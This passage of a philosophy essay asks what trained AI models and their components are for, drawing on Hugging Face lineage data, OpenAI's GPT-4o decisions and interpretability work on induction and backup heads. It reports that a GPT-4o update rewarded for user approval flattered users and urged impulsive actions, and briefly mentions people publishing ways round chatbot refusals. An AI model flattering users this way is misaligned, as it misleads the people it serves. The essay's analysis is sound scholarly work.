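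They admit that their account isn't quantitative, that they don't know what corresponds to genes, and that scientists rather than papers may be the right units. Their account is more a proposal for how to look at the field than evidence about what any model is for.

For *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem*, Laufer, Oderinwale and Kleinberg (2025) collected records of 1.86 million models from Hugging Face, a site where developers publish models for others to use and adapt. Many records name a parent model, so they could draw family trees. IBM's Granite 3.1, for instance, heads a tree of 147 models. It has eighteen children. Thirteen are quantizations (versions with less precise numbers, which take up less memory) and five are fine-tuned. Only two of the eighteen, both fine-tuned, have descendants. Some lineages on the site run to nearly 40 generations.

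Laufer and colleagues measured inheritance by treating each model's metadata, a short text listing such things as its licence, languages and task, as its DNA. They scored two models as similar if the same terms appeared in both texts, with rare terms counting for more. Relatives were much more alike than random pairs, but siblings were more alike than parent and child. Random mutation would give the reverse, because two siblings would differ from each other by both sets of changes, but each would differ from the parent by only one. Laufer and colleagues infer that mutations are fast and directed, with different developers changing the same parent in similar ways.

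They also measured mutation in single traits:

mutation = 1 − (traits that parent and child share ÷ traits that either has).

If a parent model lists English, French and German and its child lists only English, they share one of three languages, so the mutation score is 2/3. A model has only one licence, so the licence score is either 0 or 1. Licences changed in 14.98% of about 320,000 parent–child links, mostly from restrictive to more permissive terms, sometimes apparently in breach of the parent's licence. The listed task changed in 23% of cases. Languages shifted towards English, and a child's documentation was on average about half as long as its parent's.

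The study compared metadata, which describes the models, rather than their weights, and this matters for the result about siblings. A fine-tuned model's tags name its parent, so two siblings share a tag that the parent lacks. If the comparison included those tags, they made siblings look more alike. The models' documentation showed the same pattern, but about 30% of derivative models have documentation that mentions automatic generation, and shared software could also produce some of that resemblance.

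Still, the family trees are good evidence that models descend from one another with changes, but weaker evidence of selection. A new licence shows what a developer altered when making the child, but not whether people then kept the child because of that change. A lineage can also end for reasons unrelated to its performance. On OpenAI's platform, customers' fine-tuned versions shut down on the same date as the model underneath, however well they work. To find out what a model was kept for, one has to look at the particular decisions to keep it.

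### GPT-4o

OpenAI put the language model GPT-4o into its chatbot, ChatGPT, in May 2024. It later reversed two decisions about the model and publicly explained why, so the record of these decisions is unusually full.

The first reversal was of an update that OpenAI released on 24 and 25 April 2025. OpenAI had added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. It believes that this and other changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting flattery. Some expert testers said that the new version felt slightly off, but the small number of users who tried it in an A/B test seemed to like it, so OpenAI launched it. The updated model flattered people, validated their doubts and urged them into impulsive actions. Within days OpenAI restored the previous version. In an earlier statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI said that it had focused too much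 on short-term feedback.

In August 2025 OpenAI released GPT-5 and removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT without notice. Users complained, and within a day or so Sam Altman, the chief executive, promised to bring GPT-4o back for Plus subscribers. He added that the company would watch usage to decide how long to support it (Willison, 2025). Roytburg (2025) attributes the reversal to a backlash against GPT-5's colder persona. By 12 August every paying user had GPT-4o in the menu again.

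OpenAI (2026) gives two reasons for keeping GPT-4o, both from paying users. They needed more time to move certain kinds of work, such as creative ideation, to another model, and they preferred GPT-4o's conversational style and warmth. The first reason is partly about the effort of switching, which would favour keeping almost any model that people were used to. The second is about an effect of GPT-4o in particular. However, these are a company's public explanations, and OpenAI also had an obvious interest in keeping subscribers. The statements don't show how much each consideration counted.

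If warmth was the main reason GPT-4o was kept, then warmth could be what the model was for on Garson's theory. GPT-4o does resemble Boorse's gas leak in one way, since a chatbot whose users grow so attached that they protest at its removal also persists by disarming the people who could remove it. But the leak had no rivals, whereas GPT-4o sat in a menu beside GPT-5 and people chose between them, which is much closer to the competition that Garson's theory requires. Attachment may be bad for users, but the theory covers only what a trait is for, not whether it is good. A parasite's hooks, for example, have a function that is bad for its host.

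In April OpenAI went back to the older GPT-4o because it was less ingratiating than the update. In August it brought GPT-4o back partly because it was warmer than GPT-5. Selection is always between the available alternatives, so both reversals are consistent with selection for a moderate degree of warmth, much as natural selection can favour a middling birth weight. This also fits OpenAI's plan for GPT-5, which, according to Search Engine Journal, was to make it warmer but "not as annoying (to most users) as GPT-4o". Two decisions are very little evidence, though, that selection favours moderate warmth.

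In January 2026 OpenAI said that only 0.1% of users still chose GPT-4o each day. The figure was low partly because OpenAI had brought the model back only for paying users. OpenAI retired it from ChatGPT on 13 February, and users protested again (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026), this time without success. According to OpenAI's *Retiring GPT-4o and other ChatGPT models*, business customers could use it inside their own customised chatbots until 3 April. OpenAI's list of deprecations gives 14 January 2027 as the shutdown date for the two versions that remain available to outside developers.

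Some of GPT-4o's character may have persisted in later models after it was retired. OpenAI says that feedback about GPT-4o directly shaped the personality of GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2. If a colder GPT-4o would have led to colder successors, then their warmth is a copy of its warmth in Millikan's sense, whether or not they inherited any of its weights. This lineage was not secure, however, since OpenAI removed GPT-5.1 from ChatGPT in March 2026.

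### Whether this kind of selection is only intention

Houkes and Vermaas object that an artefact's history depends on the deliberation of its designers and users. Hearts spread because they pumped blood, and nobody had to notice that they did. GPT-4o, by contrast, came back because people at OpenAI read complaints, considered them and decided to restore it. If a model's effects influence its survival only through somebody's beliefs and wishes, then "people kept it because it translates" may only mean that they want it for translating. The evolutionary view would then reduce to the view that functions come from intentions.

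The two views can disagree. Suppose a bank keeps a fraud detector for years because its managers believe it catches fraud, but it flags accounts at random and nobody checks. The detector survived because of the managers' belief, not because it caught fraud, since it caught no more than chance would. So it lacks the selected-effects function of catching fraud, although the managers intend it to catch fraud. If they had checked, and believed in the detector because of its record, catching fraud would explain their belief and so help explain why the detector survived, even though they kept it deliberately.

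The April update is the opposite case, because an effect that nobody wanted helped a model succeed. OpenAI's written rules for its models discourage sycophancy, but the update passed its trial because users approved of it, and the company says such feedback can favour agreeable answers. Darwin similarly described how animal breeders could transform a breed over generations just by keeping their best animals, without intending to change it.

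This reply works best when people respond to a general impression. It is weaker when a firm writes down what it wants, tests for exactly that and keeps the version with the highest score. In that case both views give the model the same function, and I think the firm's intention explains more, because it also explains why the firm ran that test.

*Biological and cultural proper functions in comparative perspective* accepts that artefacts have proper functions but abandons much of the biological theory. It argues that selection does not correctly identify proper functions and that fitness has no cultural counterpart, and it recommends studying how people reproduce and use things instead. The Hugging Face data illustrate the problem with fitness. The most downloaded model in the data detects explicit images, but the image generator FLUX.1-dev has the most children, and biology offers no obvious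 rule for deciding which is fitter.

Houkes and Vermaas's other objection is that the first artefact of its kind isn't a copy of anything. A defender who doesn't want to appeal to the model's training history needs Millikan's derived functions. Roloff argues in *The Indispensability of Relational, Adapted, and Derived Proper Functions* that every selected-effects theory needs them.

In Millikan's example, a chameleon's colour-changing mechanism evolved to match its skin to whatever is behind it. If the chameleon sits on a pattern that no chameleon has ever sat on, its skin pattern still has the function of matching that background, because that is what the mechanism is for. On Millikan's account, a model would derive its functions from the program that trains it. That program also has a history of selection, since developers have copied gradient descent from project to project because it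 produces models that fit the data. If fitting models to data is therefore the program's function, a model trained on a new task can derive the function of doing that task, even if there was no earlier model of its kind.

This account doesn't appeal directly to the developers' intentions for the model. But developers choose the data and the loss, usually with a purpose in mind, whereas nobody chose the chameleon's background for a reason. A critic can therefore say that the account still relies on intention at an earlier point. I think the derived function survives this objection because it depends on the data the developers actually used. If they meant to train a model on medical scans but loaded the wrong folder, the model's derived function would depend on the data in that folder.

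### Which stage counts

Pretraining, fine-tuning and users' choices can favour different effects of the same component. For example, a component might make a model agree with whatever opinion the user has stated. In pretraining, this could lower the loss because replies on many websites agree with the post above them. Graders in fine-tuning might then mark down agreement with false claims, which would weaken the component without removing it. After release, users might prefer a version in which it is stronger, because they like being agreed with.

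Godfrey-Smith proposed in 1994 that a trait's function is the effect that explains why selection maintained it in the recent past. His theory is meant for traits whose usefulness has changed. If all past selection counted equally, the wings of a flightless bird would still be for flying. Under his theory, the component in the example would now have the function of pleasing users, regardless of how it affected the loss in pretraining.

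But users choose whole models, so components that didn't affect their choice are kept too. Users' choices can explain why a particular component survived only if they had alternatives that differed in it. Buller, drawing on Godfrey-Smith, makes this a requirement of what he calls the strong theory, on which past instances of a trait must have been selected over alternatives because of the effect in question. OpenAI's A/B test did compare alternatives, but the April update changed several things at once, including how the model handled memory and recent information, so users' approval of the update doesn't show which change they approved of.

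The recent-selection theory has the opposite problem with abilities that never vary. Every model in ChatGPT's menu writes grammatical English, so no recent user has chosen one over another for its grammar. Taken strictly, the theory implies that the components that make the English grammatical have lost that function, although every user relies on it. The same problem arises in biology, where a trait can persist for a long time only because no variant without it appears.

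The most sensible way to repair the theory is to date selection separately for each component, by the last time versions of that component competed. For grammar this was probably during training, and for agreeableness it may have been during a test on users. Applying the theory then requires a record of which versions developers compared and how they differed, which companies rarely publish.

Even with that repair, the theory has trouble with retired models. Suppose a company stops running a chatbot but stores its weights for historians. If the file's value as a record is the only recent reason for keeping it, the theory seems to imply that the model's function is now to be a record rather than to converse. This conflicts with how people usually think about retired objects, since most would say that a car in a museum is still for driving.

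## The view that functions come from what people want the model for

On this view, a model is an artefact like any other, and its purpose comes from the people who design, deploy or use it. A car in a museum is still for driving because its makers built it to carry people along roads. Similarly, a chatbot whose weights are stored in an archive is still for conversing because its developers made it to converse, whatever the company's reason for keeping the file.

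The usual definition of an artefact also fits this view. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy defines an artefact as an object that someone made intentionally to accomplish a purpose, an idea rooted in Aristotle's claim that the form of a crafted thing exists in its maker's mind. Philosophers can hold this view about tools and a different one about organs. *A Companion to the Philosophy of Technology* cites Neander, who helped develop the selected-effects theory, as someone who takes an artefact's functions to be the capacities or purposes for which agents make or select it.

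A trained model only partly fits Aristotle's picture, because its developers had a translator in mind before training but not its weights. *Artifacts and mind-dependence* (2021) argues that something is an artefact of a certain kind only if it is the successful product of an intention to make a thing of that kind, and denies that automated production is a counterexample. If that is right, a model can be a translator by intention even though a program set its weights. It is much less clear what to say about a unit inside the model that nobody intended to make.

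Not everyone accepts this view, even for simple objects. Eaton (2020), in *Artifacts and Their Functions*, calls the idea that function depends on the maker's intentions "fatally flawed". Appealing to intention alone does leave gaps, since a maker can intend an object to do something impossible. Houkes and Vermaas designed their ICE theory to close some of these gaps.

### The ICE theory

Houkes and Vermaas start from how people use an artefact. A use plan is a series of actions, including some manipulation of the artefact, that someone carries out to reach a goal. For a kettle, the plan is to fill it, switch it on, wait and pour, and the goal is hot water. For a translation model, the plan might be to paste in a foreign letter, ask for English and check the names against the original. Houkes and Vermaas see designing as mainly developing such plans and communicating them to others. Often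 the designer also has to make a new object, because no existing one would serve.

Their theory, in *Technical Functions*, is about when a person may ascribe a function to an artefact. The initials stand for intentional, causal-role and evolutionist. In outline, someone may ascribe to an artefact the function of doing F, relative to a use plan, if:

- (I) they believe that the artefact can do F when someone carries out the plan, and that the plan, if it succeeds, will succeed partly because the artefact does F;
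- (C) they can justify both beliefs, for example from tests, scientific knowledge or testimony;
- (E) the people who developed the plan chose the artefact for its capacity to do F and communicated the plan to others.

The translation model's developers believe that it can turn French into English, and that this is why people who follow the instructions end up understanding their letters. They have test results to support both beliefs, and they publish the instructions. A user who has read the instructions and trusts the developers can ascribe the function too. But a firm that calls its chatbot a diagnostician without evidence fails condition C. The theory doesn't require earlier translation models, so it also applies to the first one. It also allows a model to have a function it fails to perform, because a justified belief can be false. If a disk error has damaged one copy, a user who doesn't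 know about the damage still has good reason to ascribe the function, even though that copy won't work properly.

The condition called "evolutionist" resembles evolution in that a plan, like a trait, is passed from one person to the next. The name may still seem generous, since the condition doesn't require variation or competition. In their later survey, Houkes and Vermaas say that simply joining the three families of theory together keeps their faults or creates new ones. They think it is better to correct one family with elements of the others, and they count ICE as a theory of this sort, along with rival theories by Krohs and by Longy.

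Condition C raises a worry about neural networks because, according to Páez (2025) in *Explainability of Algorithms*, their inner workings are inaccessible to any human being, including their designers. For the model as a whole, though, the ICE theory requires only grounds to believe that the model can translate, and a record of good translations supplies them. Durán (2026), in *Beyond Transparency*, defends the more general claim that people can be justified in relying on an algorithm's output without being able to see how the algorithm works. His theory of justification is externalist, meaning that what justifies a belief may lie outside what the believer can cite. The ICE theory is stricter because it requires the person to be able to give the justification.

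People can also lose their justification for ascribing a function. *A moving target in AI-assisted decision-making* (Hatherley 2025) describes "update opacity", which arises when users cannot understand how or why an update has changed a system's behaviour. Suppose a doctor relies on published tests of a diagnostic model, and the developer replaces the weights overnight. Until someone tests the new weights, the doctor may no longer be justified in ascribing the function, even if the new model diagnoses just as well. That result is reasonable for a theory of when people may *say* that a model is for diagnosis, but it would be strange for a theory of what the model is for, because the model's performance may not have changed. Selected-effects theories avoid the problem because they base function on the model's history, which the doctor's ignorance does not affect.

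### Hurshman's argument about components

Peter Kroes (2010) observes that engineers assume both artefacts and their components have functions. The ICE theory extends easily to the parts of a radio. An engineer who puts in a capacitor believes that it can smooth a current and that this helps the radio to work. The engineer can support these beliefs with a handbook, and chose the capacitor for that capacity. No engineer has this relation to the unit that detects edges in an image model.

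Hurshman's *Do opaque algorithms have functions?* (2024) turns this difference into an argument. According to *Doing without etiological functions in AI metasemantics*, a 2026 conference abstract that replies to it, Hurshman argues that components of opaque neural networks lack functions derived from intentions, because engineers lack the necessary beliefs about how the components work. Set out in steps, the reasoning is:

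1. A component has a function derived from intentions only if the engineers have suitable beliefs about what it does and how that helps the system.
2. The components of an opaque network emerge through training, and its engineers don't have such beliefs about them.
3. Therefore, these components have no functions derived from intentions.

The argument is valid, and the second premise is true of most components when a model is released. It needs some qualification, though, because developers do have beliefs about the kinds of part they put into the architecture. They include attention heads so that the model can carry information from earlier words to later ones, and an attention head can have that function on the ICE theory. But they don't know, for example, that one particular head has come to match closing brackets with opening ones.

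Researchers can sometimes discover what a component does after training, as Li and colleagues did when they found the record of the board inside Othello-GPT. The ICE theory fairly clearly implies that this discovery alone does not give the component a function. Knowing about the component satisfies the theory's conditions on belief, but nobody selected it for what it does or gave anyone a plan for using it. If the developer then builds a monitor that reads the component's activity, and gives its staff instructions for the monitor, the component does acquire a function within that plan. But this function is to inform the staff, which is different from whatever the component was already doing for the model.

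The conclusion is also narrower than Hurshman's title might suggest. It rules out only functions derived from intentions, so someone who accepts it can still hold that the edge detector has an evolutionary function, from training, or a causal-role function. The argument could even help the evolutionary view, because if people's purposes don't give a model's parts their functions, training history looks like the natural place to find a standard that those parts can fail to meet.

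The first premise is the weak point. People have often relied on processes they didn't understand. Bakers used leaven for thousands of years before anyone knew about yeast, and it would be odd to deny that the yeast in their dough was for raising it. A defender of the premise could reply that the bakers at least had a belief about the leaven, which they could see and handle. But they had no belief about the yeast cells, which correspond to the units of a network.

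### Deployment functions and Roman concrete

*Doing without etiological functions in AI metasemantics* rejects the first premise. (Metasemantics is the study of what gives something its meaning or content, which here means what makes a model's internal state represent one thing rather than another.) According to the abstract, when people design, deploy or use a system to do G, a component that contributes to G by doing F has the deployment function of doing F. People need a purpose for the system, but they don't need any beliefs about the component.

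The abstract's example is the concrete of ancient Roman harbours, which is unusually durable in seawater because certain minerals in it form plate-like structures that resist fracture. Jackson and colleagues, whose 2017 study the abstract cites, identify the minerals as phillipsite and Al-tobermorite and attribute them to reactions between water and rock in the concrete. The Romans couldn't have conceived of any of this, but they wanted concrete that would withstand the sea, and the plates enable it to do so. This is why, according to the abstract, the minerals had the function of forming the plates.

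Training a model is much like what the Roman builders did. They chose ingredients and a method, and the useful structure then formed by itself. Developers choose an architecture and data, and the edge detector forms during training. In both cases people wanted only the overall result.

The example is weaker evidence against the evolutionary view than it looks. If Roman builders kept using their recipe because earlier harbours had lasted, then the plates help explain why people kept making the concrete, and a selected-effects theorist can say that the minerals were for forming the plates. The first batch is a better test, because nobody had yet selected the recipe for its results, but the builders already wanted the harbour to last. On the deployment account, the minerals had their function from the start, and many people would probably agree.

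The account also has a less surprising implication for the weight file that matches a trained translator by luck. Once someone uses the file to translate, its components have the same deployment functions as the trained file's components have in that use. Likewise, if people run both DQN and its mimic to score points, a component that walks the player into a trap has no deployment function in either, regardless of why it survived training. This is a strong point in favour of deployment functions for anyone who finds it unbelievable that two identical files in identical use could differ in what their parts are for.

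### Three requirements

The abstract sets three requirements for a function to ground representation in AI systems: normativity, misrepresentation and explanatory relevance. It accepts that evolutionary functions meet the first two but argues that only deployment functions meet all three.

A function is normative if a component that fails to perform it is at fault, not merely different. Causal-role functions aren't normative by themselves, so the deployment account takes its standard from the purpose of the whole system. People want the spam filter to stop spam, so the filter is *supposed* to stop it, and a component that doesn't make its characteristic contribution to stopping spam is malfunctioning.

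The deployment account depends heavily on the word "characteristic". If the account is read as a full definition, a component has the function of doing F when it contributes to G by doing F. But a component that has stopped doing F no longer contributes in this way, so it seems to lose its function just when it should count as malfunctioning. Causal-role theories have long faced this difficulty, and the deployment account shares it because its treatment of components is a causal-role theory. Houkes and Vermaas's warning about simple combinations applies here.

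The definition can be mended if the component does F on most messages and fails on a few, because its usual contribution can set the standard. If it has stopped doing F altogether in one damaged copy, the other copies can set the standard. *An artifact is to use* (Hughes 2009) defines malfunction as being unable to perform as well as "normal" tokens of the same type, and one can apply this idea to parts. But if a later round of fine-tuning has ruined the component in every copy that still exists, it is a broken spam detector rather than a useless unit only because it used to detect spam. The abstract denies only that the history of *training* matters, so its account is compatible with this, but accepting it would still mean conceding that what a part is for can depend on its past.

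Misrepresentation is easier to handle. A component whose function is to carry information about P misrepresents when it fails to do so. Suppose a unit in the spam filter is active when a message asks for bank details, and its activity usually helps the filter catch fraud. If the unit is then active for a message about a river bank, it misrepresents that message, because its function is to indicate requests for bank details and the message contains none. An occasional failure like this is enough for misrepresentation, and the unit still has its function because of its good record on other messages.

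According to the abstract, evolutionary functions fail the third requirement, explanatory relevance. Researchers in interpretability, the study of what goes on inside trained models, attribute contents to a model's internal states for practical reasons. Citing *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* by Sharkey and colleagues (2025), the abstract lists predicting failures, reducing bad behaviour and building models that serve people better, and describes these concerns as largely unrelated to a model's history. Researchers typically want to know how a component contributes to the tasks people now use the model for, and that contribution may differ from the role that training stabilised.

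Pretraining might keep a component because it continues popular falsehoods. If the model is now used to answer factual questions, saying that this component performs its function perfectly is of little use to someone trying to improve the answers. On the deployment account, producing falsehoods is not the component's function, because it contributes nothing to correct answers. This account is more useful for deciding what to repair.

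But the abstract also lists predicting failures, and the past can be very informative for that purpose. Anyone who knew that OpenAI had rewarded its April 2025 update for users' approval had reason to expect flattery in conversations that nobody had tested. A defender of deployment functions can accept this and say that the training record is only evidence about the model. A mechanic may ask how a car has been driven in order to guess which part will fail, without thinking that the function of the brakes depends on the answer. This is a good reply, so although experiments can test how useful training records are in practice, their usefulness cannot by itself show that functions are historical.

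It also limits what the charge of irrelevance can establish. If researchers can use history as evidence without accepting historical functions, they can also use present purposes to decide which behaviour to fix without accepting that those purposes determine what a component represents. Purposes can also change suddenly. A firm might move a model from customer service to sorting legal documents without changing its weights. A component that carried information about angry customers, and helped to soothe them, would lose that deployment function and perhaps gain another. If a researcher had already worked out what the component responds to and how it affects the output, nearly all of that explanation would still hold.

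### Conflicting users and misuse

The definition of a system's deployment function includes the phrase "design, deploy or use", and people may do each of these for a different purpose. Imagine an airline that deploys a chatbot to keep refunds low, while its customers use it to get refunds. The chatbot has both deployment functions. One component registers that a customer wants money back, and another steers the conversation towards vouchers. The steering component serves the airline's purpose and obstructs the customers'.

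This is no more contradictory than a lock keeping out both a burglar and an owner who has lost the key. But it does mean that whether the chatbot malfunctioned depends on whose purpose we have in mind. The ICE theory already implies this, because it ties every function to a use plan. What a component *represents* probably doesn't vary between the parties in this case, though it would be more troubling if it did. The information that a customer wants a refund helps the chatbot both to find the right form and to avoid mentioning it, so the first component represents the same thing relative to either purpose.

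Misuse is harder for the account to handle. If someone uses a chatbot to write fraudulent emails, then under the current definition, writing them is one of its deployment functions. A component that makes the chatbot refuse would interfere with that function, so the refusal would look like a failure. The definition is also loose enough that anyone who uses a translation model to produce filler text for a page layout gives it that function, so the account doesn't separate proper functions from accidental ones.

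A narrower idea of malfunction, such as the one in *The Metaphysics of Malfunction* (Baker 2009), would help. On this account, an artefact malfunctions only when a competent operator tries to use it for its intended function, in conditions for which it was designed, and it fails even though performing that function is physically possible. A car that has run out of petrol isn't malfunctioning, and neither is a computer that a two-year-old can't operate. If the intended function is the one the designers had in mind, the refusal isn't a malfunction either, because they didn't intend the model to help with fraud. However, always giving priority to the designers' purposes rules out functions that users seem entitled to confer, such as telling the time with Cummins's fallen slab, or a use for a language model that a hospital discovers and the model's developer never considered.

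The ICE theory does a little better because it requires a plan that someone has communicated, so a single user's whim doesn't qualify. But people who find a way round a chatbot's refusals can publish the wording, explain how to use it and show that it works, which seems to meet all three conditions. Houkes and Vermaas could call such use improper because the wider community rejects the plan. That is sensible, but it separates proper uses from improper ones by social acceptance rather than by intentions, since the fraudsters' intentions are just as real as anyone else's.

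Baker's view and the ICE theory also differ on purposes that no device could achieve. Baker allows that an amulet can have the function of harming its owner's enemies, though its failure to do so is not a malfunction. By the same reasoning, a model that a firm sells for predicting lottery numbers would have the function of predicting them. On the ICE theory, the model lacks this function because nobody can justify the belief that it can predict the numbers. The deployment account as stated matches Baker's view about the whole system, but no component could have a function derived from that purpose, because none helps to predict the numbers.

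### Models with many uses, and components that nobody wants

A spam filter has an obvious purpose, but it is harder to say what a general chatbot is for, because people use it to draft letters, write programs, practise Spanish and do many things its developers never thought of. If its deployment function were to do whatever its users ask, there would be almost no standard to judge it by until someone made a request, and every refusal would be a failure. Giving it a separate function for each use would produce an endless list.

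Components may be less of a problem for this account than the system that contains them. An attention head that copies a name from earlier in a text helps with letters, summaries and computer programs in which the same variable appears twice. Its contribution can be described the same way in all of these uses, just as a computer's adding circuit is for adding whether the owner is doing accounts or playing a game. So a model can lack a single purpose while many of its components have quite definite functions. The account is less informative about a component that matters in only one rare use, because its function would then depend on whether anyone uses the model that way.

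The most serious difficulty comes from components that work against everyone's purposes. Suppose a programming assistant has a component that detects how careless the existing code is and makes the model continue careless code with more mistakes. Pretraining could well produce such a component, since careless code tends to precede more careless code in the training text. No designer, deployer or user wants the component, and it contributes to nothing people use the assistant to do, so it has no deployment function. It isn't malfunctioning either, because there is nothing it is supposed to do.

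The deployment view can treat the component as simply harmful. But the abstract introduced deployment functions to explain what internal states *represent*, and if representation requires a deployment function, a component without one represents nothing. A researcher who wants to predict when the assistant will write faulty code needs to say that the component represents how careless the code is, and that the model's next line depends on it. The evolutionary view allows this, because the component helped lower the loss in pretraining by carrying that information.

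A defender could look for a use in which the same information is helpful. Perhaps some people ask the assistant to review their code, and the component contributes to the review. The component would then have a function and a content. But whether it represents carelessness while the assistant is writing code would depend on whether anybody ever asks for reviews, which seems irrelevant to the mistakes the researcher wants to predict. The defender could instead say that the component merely responds to careless code and that talk of representation is loose in such cases. This is a major concession, because predicting failures was one of the aims supposed to favour deployment functions over evolutionary ones.

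## The view that a function is a present causal role, and what training records add

A researcher does not need to decide what any component of a programming assistant is for to learn a lot about when the assistant will write careless code. The researcher finds a component that is more active when the existing code is careless, switches it off, and checks whether the next lines improve. If they do, the component contributes to the careless code, and that contribution is a causal-role function in Cummins's sense.

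Much interpretability research works this way, especially mechanistic interpretability. Saphra and Wiegreffe (2024), in *Mechanistic?*, distinguish four uses of the word "mechanistic", and the narrowest technical one requires a claim about causes. Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, define the field by its explanations, which must concern the model itself, refer to real things in it, describe causes and be falsifiable. Neither definition mentions how a part of the model came to be there.

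Because of this restraint, a researcher can do the whole analysis on the finished weights, which matters because companies seldom release training records. Philosophers who disagree about what functions are can also accept the same result. Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues (2025) argue in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy* that there is no single correct way to divide a model into parts. The best division depends on the researcher's goal, such as controlling the model's outputs or detecting deception. Cummins's functions similarly depend on which capacity the researcher chooses to explain.

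### Induction heads

An induction head is an attention head that helps a model continue a pattern from earlier in the same text. *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (Olsson, Elhage and colleagues, 2022) illustrates this with the opening of a Harry Potter book, where the name "Dursleys" recurs. A model reads text as tokens, which are words or fragments of words, and "Dursleys" is split into "D", "urs" and "leys". When "urs" appears again, the model can predict "leys" because "leys" followed it last time.

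The simplest version uses two heads in different layers. In the earlier layer, a previous-token head adds to each position information about the token just before it, so the position of "leys" carries a record that "urs" preceded it. In the later layer, the induction head compares the current token with these records. At the second "urs", the matching record is the one at "leys", so the head gives that position most of its weight ("attends" to it) and raises the probability that "leys" comes next.

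To find such heads in larger models, Olsson and colleagues tested the models on a sequence of random tokens followed by the same sequence. Because the tokens were random, knowing which words usually go together was no help. The researchers counted a head as an induction head if, on the repeat, it attended to the token that had come next the first time and its output raised that token's score.

They then removed heads and measured the effect on the capacity they wanted to explain, in-context learning. They measured this capacity by how much lower the loss is on the 500th token of a text than on the 50th. In models with more than one layer, the difference settles at about 0.4. Since the loss is a logarithm, the model gives the right token about 1.5 times as much probability late in the text as early on (e^0.4 ≈ 1.5). In small models made only of attention layers, almost all of this improvement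 appeared to come from induction heads.

Olsson and colleagues had only correlational evidence for large models, but later experiments have added some causal evidence. *A circuit for predicting hierarchical structure in-context in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that without their induction heads, models with 0.5 and 1.5 billion weights did no better than chance at predicting artificial sequences. A model with 3 billion weights stayed above chance but did far worse than before. Removing the same number of other heads at random made little difference, so the decline came from losing the induction heads in particular.

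How much induction heads contribute also depends on the capacity in question. *How Depth Growth and Looping Shape In-Context Learning in Language Models* (2026) compares them with function-vector heads, which pass on a summary of the task that a prompt illustrates. Removing function-vector heads did more harm to learning a task from a few examples, while removing induction heads did more harm to the general improvement over the course of a text. An analyst using Cummins's definition can report both results without deciding which one shows what an induction head is really for.

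### What the analysis leaves out

Continuing the pattern is also a mistake at one point in the Harry Potter passage, where "Mrs Potter" first appears after two mentions of "Mrs Dursley". Olsson and colleagues found that models got worse at predicting "Potter" here while induction heads were forming in training, because they gave too much probability to the beginning of "Dursley". If induction heads are responsible, a causal-role analysis doesn't settle whether they have failed. It shows only that the same activity lowers the loss on most repetitions and raises it on this one.

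The causal-role theory's problem with malfunction also arises when a model is damaged. Suppose converting the weights to a less precise format stops one induction head from matching tokens. A researcher who then removes that head can report only that it contributes nothing. To call the head broken, the researcher needs a standard from outside the theory, such as the model's deployment function or what the head did in training.

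Researchers often introduce a standard of correctness when they choose a task. In *Interpretability in the Wild*, Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022) studied how GPT-2 small, an early language model, completes the sentence "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to". They counted "Mary" as the right answer, and the model preferred it to "John" in 99.3% of sentences of this form. They also found two attention heads that reliably lower the right name's score. Wang and colleagues speculate that these heads help the model hedge, since the loss is very high when a model is confident and wrong. If training kept the heads for that reason, they are performing their function and look faulty only because of the task the researchers chose.

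### Backup heads

Wang and colleagues traced the completion to 26 of GPT-2 small's 144 attention heads. Some detect that "John" has occurred twice, and others use this to steer attention away from "John". Three name-mover heads then attend to the remaining name and copy it to the output.

To check that they had found every head that copies the name, Wang and colleagues knocked out all three name movers at once. They replaced each head's output with its average over similar sentences about three unrelated people, which removes the information about who is who. To their surprise, the difference between the two names' scores fell by only 5%, because other heads had taken over the copying. They named the eight with the largest effect backup name movers.

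These heads can copy the name when the name movers are missing, so they have that causal role relative to the model's ability to tolerate damage. But this does little to establish that they are *for* backup. When a railway line closes, its passengers may crowd onto an ordinary bus that happens to go the same way, or onto a replacement bus hired by the railway company. Only the replacement bus is for carrying the railway's passengers, and counting the passengers on each bus would not show which was which.

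Wang and colleagues suggest that the backup heads may result from dropout, a training technique that sets some of a network's internal values to zero at random on each step. If the name movers' contribution was sometimes missing, weights that let other heads make up for it would have lowered the loss on those steps. The backup heads would then be like the replacement bus, because compensation would help explain why those weights persisted, and backup would be the heads' selected-effects function. They didn't test this idea. One reason to doubt it is that dropout usually removes scattered values rather than whole heads, so training would hardly ever have silenced all three name movers together.

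Under other possible training histories, backup would be an accident. Before the knockout, only four of the eight heads behaved much like name movers. Two copied both names equally, one favoured the first mention of the repeated name, and one seemed to track the subjects of clauses. Some of them may therefore have a regular use in other kinds of sentence. Wang and colleagues say that gradient descent is unlikely to produce perfectly redundant parts, and that redundancy is more likely to appear when one studies only a narrow task. A backup head could even have been a name mover until other heads took over most of that role later in training.

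*Copy Suppression* (2023) also reports that backup heads attend less to the name while the name movers are working, and more once the name movers have been removed. An ordinary job elsewhere doesn't explain this change, and it looks as if the heads are there as backups. But training might have favoured the lower attention itself, because the model would be overconfident if too many heads copied the same name.

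The heads that lower a name's score also partly compensate for the loss of the name movers, but in a different way. They suppress names that other heads promote, so when the name movers are removed, they have less to suppress and lower the right name's score less. Suppression is enough to explain this effect without assuming that training selected for backup.

Compensation also occurs in models other than GPT-2 and on text other than sentences about Mary and John. *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* (2024) measured it in Pythia-1B, an open model with about a billion weights, on a million tokens of the kind of text the model was trained on. When the experimenters removed a head from one of the later layers, the rest of the model often made up for part of that head's contribution. They found the same in models of other sizes and families. A quirk of one circuit is therefore a poor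 explanation, but the results don't show whether compensation comes from selection for robustness or is a by-product of other work, because either could be widespread.

Two training runs that start from the same random weights, one with dropout and one without, would help to decide whether the backup heads are for backup. There would be a good case that they are if they formed only in the run with dropout, and if removing them partway through raised the loss mainly on steps where dropout had weakened the name movers. If they formed equally well without dropout, Wang and colleagues' explanation would be wrong. Saved versions of the model could also show whether the backup heads had once been name movers.

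### The case against studying only finished models

Naomi Saphra argues in *Interpretability Creationism*, a 2023 essay in the online magazine The Gradient, that researchers who look only at finished models easily mistake a pleasing story for an explanation. She compares them to the Europeans who, for centuries, thought a nesting bird was honoured to find a cuckoo's egg in its nest. They had correctly observed the bird feeding the chick, but because they didn't know how the cuckoo's behaviour evolved, they thought the bird was a gracious host when it was being tricked.

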